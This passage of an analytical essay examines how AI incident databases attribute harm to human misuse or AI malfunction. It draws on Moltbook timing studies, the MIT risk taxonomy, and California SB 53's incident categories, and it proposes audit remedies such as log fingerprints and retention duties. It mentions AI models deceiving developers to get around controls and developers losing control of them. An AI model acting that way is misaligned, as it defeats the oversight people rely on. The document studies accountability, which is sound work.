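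These results make it likely that people played a large part in the posts that alarmed the public, but the percentages are uncertain. Li did not know the true status of any account. Also, 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify, so the 54.8% of classified accounts amounts to about 10% of all accounts.

The cut-offs may also misclassify agents that nobody prompted. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random. Its score is about 0.7, which puts it in the middle group. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the time. A site outage would also distort the score if the calculation counted it as a gap. With ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours caused by an outage, a perfectly regular agent would score about 1.5 and look human-influenced.

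Li relies mainly on such an outage to validate the method. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, and every agent then needed new login details. Li reports that accounts with irregular timing came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but elsewhere says that agents on a schedule resumed before their human operators did because they needed no manual work. Li also gives the outage as about 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. Until these inconsistencies are resolved, the outage provides little support for the method.

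*Autoreflection* (2026), a study of Moltbook agents, accepts regular timing as good evidence of automation, since no person posts on the minute around the clock for a week. It treats irregular timing as weaker evidence of a person, because an agent may wake early when someone mentions it or miss a turn when its owner's laptop is off. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which adapts Li's method to online markets, claims only to find "automation-consistent behavior".

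Automated accounts also aren't necessarily autonomous. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li reads this as a coordinated operation that people ran with scripts, which would make the accounts automated but not autonomous.

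Timing can at best show whether somebody was steering an agent while it worked. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners of Moltbook agents write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and could use these files to order manipulation or spam. An agent with such a file can carry out its owner's wishes for weeks on a perfectly regular schedule. Northgate's director could also have given one order on Thursday and not touched the agent again.

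Other researchers have been careful about what they conclude from Moltbook data. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some content may come from people imitating agents, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) didn't verify that its accounts were non-human. The journalists who made the site famous were much less careful, and incident databases depend heavily on news coverage.

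### How databases record who meant it

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) contains the most widely used scheme for sorting AI risks by cause. It classifies harms by who caused them (a human, an AI or "other"), whether they were intentional, and whether they came before or after deployment. A harm counts as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. By that definition, the damage from Northgate's open target was intentional if the director expected it, even without wanting it. But an AI can also pursue the goal, so "intentional" doesn't always mean that a person intended anything.

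The scheme began as a way to sort risks described in other publications, where "who caused it" means whoever the publication blames. The AI Incident Database applies the scheme to real events with much the same wording, and its coders record whoever the source presents "as the main cause". If Northgate blames the agent in a press release and newspapers repeat the claim, a coder who follows the rule correctly will record the AI as the cause.

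The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to apply these labels to reports from that database. It now classes about half of all incidents as intentional. That share has risen every year since 2021, as has the share it attributes to humans. We can infer little from these totals about how often people get away with blaming AI agents, because about half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and someone who makes a fake video of a politician rarely claims that the software chose to make it.

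The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small pilot study that checked the tracker's labels. Two experts were told to classify ten incidents using only the raw reports, and then settled their differences. On cause, all eight language models matched the experts' final answers more closely than the experts had at first matched each other. This is encouraging evidence of consistency, but the check can't detect a successful lie, because experts and models that read the same false statement will agree on the same wrong label.

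California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful models, sorts events differently. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
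- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain causes, including a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". That wording covers an unsupervised attack whether or not anyone intended it. It would apply equally to a director who ordered a huge attack and left it unsupervised and to one who lost control of an agent. The developer also writes the report, so it is the first to describe the cause.

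### What false labels do to the totals

Take 100 incidents, of which 60 are really misuse and 40 are really malfunction. Suppose that deployers pass off 20% of the misuse as malfunction, and that 10% of the malfunctions end up under misuse. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The record then contains

- 48 + 4 = 52 cases of misuse, and
- 36 + 12 = 48 cases of malfunction.

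The totals are off by only eight because the two errors partly cancel. But sixteen incidents have the wrong label, and a quarter of the recorded malfunctions are really misuse.

Someone who knew both error rates could undo the damage. If r is the recorded share of misuse, a is the share of misuse passed off as malfunction and b is the share of malfunction labelled misuse, then

true share of misuse = (r − b)/(1 − a − b).

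With the numbers above, this is (0.52 − 0.10)/0.70, or 60%. Without the error rates, the same record fits very different worlds:

| Misuse passed off as malfunction | Malfunction labelled misuse | True share of misuse if the record shows 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 52% |
| 0% | 10% | 47% |
| 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 65% |
| 40% | 10% | 84% |

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the true split stays at 60 and 40, but deployers start blaming AI autonomy for 40% of misuse instead of 20%. Recorded malfunctions rise from 48 to 60. A researcher comparing the two years would report a 25% increase in malfunctions, even though the true number had not changed.

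A collection with millions of entries would have the same problem, because more data reduces random error but not systematic error. Investigating a random sample in depth would help. If investigators examined 50 recorded malfunctions and found that 12 or 13 were misuse, they could estimate the share of all recorded malfunctions that were misuse at between about 13% and 37%. They would still miss cases where the deployer's pretext was convincing enough to survive the investigation.

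### Errors in both directions

False malfunction claims can lead developers to retrain a model that followed its instructions and to add restrictions that hinder honest customers. Safety researchers may also design tests around the published account and so prepare for a failure that never happened.

But readers who learn that some claims are false may discount all of them. In the example, the record lists 48 malfunctions when there were really 40. A sceptic who throws out half of the 48 is left with 24, so an overcount of 8 becomes an undercount of 16. The sceptic has probably also thrown out the strangest cases, which would give the earliest warning of a new kind of misalignment.

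Developers would often rather classify real misalignment as customer misuse or a wrong setting, because neither would require them to retrain the model or reassure every other customer. Ezell and colleagues note that developers hold the best evidence about their own systems but have poor incentives to share what they find, and that uncertainty about liability discourages them further.

It isn't clear whether blaming AI for harm that people intended is a larger source of error than blaming people for AI malfunctions. On Moltbook, people mistook human activity for AI autonomy, at least for a while. In business, the developer often has the lawyers and the logs, and it has a motive to blame people rather than its AI. A correction that assumes all lies shift blame in the same direction could make the record less accurate.

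### Remedies for the record

DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action shouldn't be the only one that approves and audits it. For incident records, this means the deployer shouldn't hold the only copy of the log. An outside company could store a full second copy, but the copy would contain a lot of private and commercially sensitive material that hackers would want.

A cheaper arrangement is to send the outside company only a fingerprint of each day's log, a short code computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. Northgate would keep its secrets but couldn't change Thursday's log undetected. Neither arrangement would record what the director said in a corridor. If Northgate deleted a log altogether, the fingerprint would prove only that the log had existed.

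Deployers can delete evidence, so they should have a duty to keep it. American courts can already punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but a deployer may let logs expire long before anyone complains. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers and deployers store complete logs for a default period, extend it if an investigation begins, and keep logs longer for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from users' accounts. They also suggest restricting which customers can arrange to have nothing stored. A fixed period is better than one the deployer chooses, because a deployer planning to blame the AI would choose a short one. The drawback is that people's messages are stored for longer, so long storage should be required only for agents that can do serious harm.

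An investigator can do little with a log without knowing whose agent it describes. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company that AI systems would run but that identifiable humans would have to own. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, so that anyone harmed could trace the action to an owner. They expect voluntary adoption won't be enough. The certificate would have spared the rival six weeks of tracing accounts. But it wouldn't show what the owner intended, and a deployer planning harm would have a strong reason to run an agent without one.

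Independent investigators come closest to establishing intent, because they can interview people and read their messages. Such investigations are also the most expensive remedy, and regulators may lack the expertise for them. The terms of an investigation matter as much as the investigators' independence. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach examined only a period that OpenAI had set. An investigator who can't look at the weeks before an incident will rarely learn what anyone planned. No agency could investigate every incident, so it should choose some at random as well as the alarming ones. The random cases would provide the error rates needed for the correction, and a deployer could never be sure that an apparently routine malfunction would go uninvestigated.

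The easiest improvement is to let coders record intent as "unknown" and to expect them to use that option. The MIT scheme already has an "other" level. Slattery and colleagues used it for 21% of the risks they coded, where the cause was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI. Coders seem to use it far less for real incidents. One count on the AI Incident Database's website had only 8 incidents with "other" as the cause, against 958 classed as post-deployment. Coders follow news reports, which usually name a culprit.

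Suppose coders had good evidence for 70 of the 100 incidents and recorded 42 as misuse, 28 as malfunction and 30 as unknown. Readers would then know that between 42% and 72% were misuse. This range includes the true figure of 60%, which the single estimate of 52% understated, although policymakers may find the range unhelpful.

The label "unknown" also has a drawback, because a guilty deployer who destroys the log would much prefer it to "misuse". Databases can reduce this advantage by recording who named the cause and whether any outsider had seen the instructions. In the ticket case, the database would record that Northgate blames its agent, that no outsider has seen the director's instructions, and that Northgate deleted the log after 30 days. Courts can go further and hold missing records against whoever should have kept them, much as the EU's new product rules do with manufacturers.
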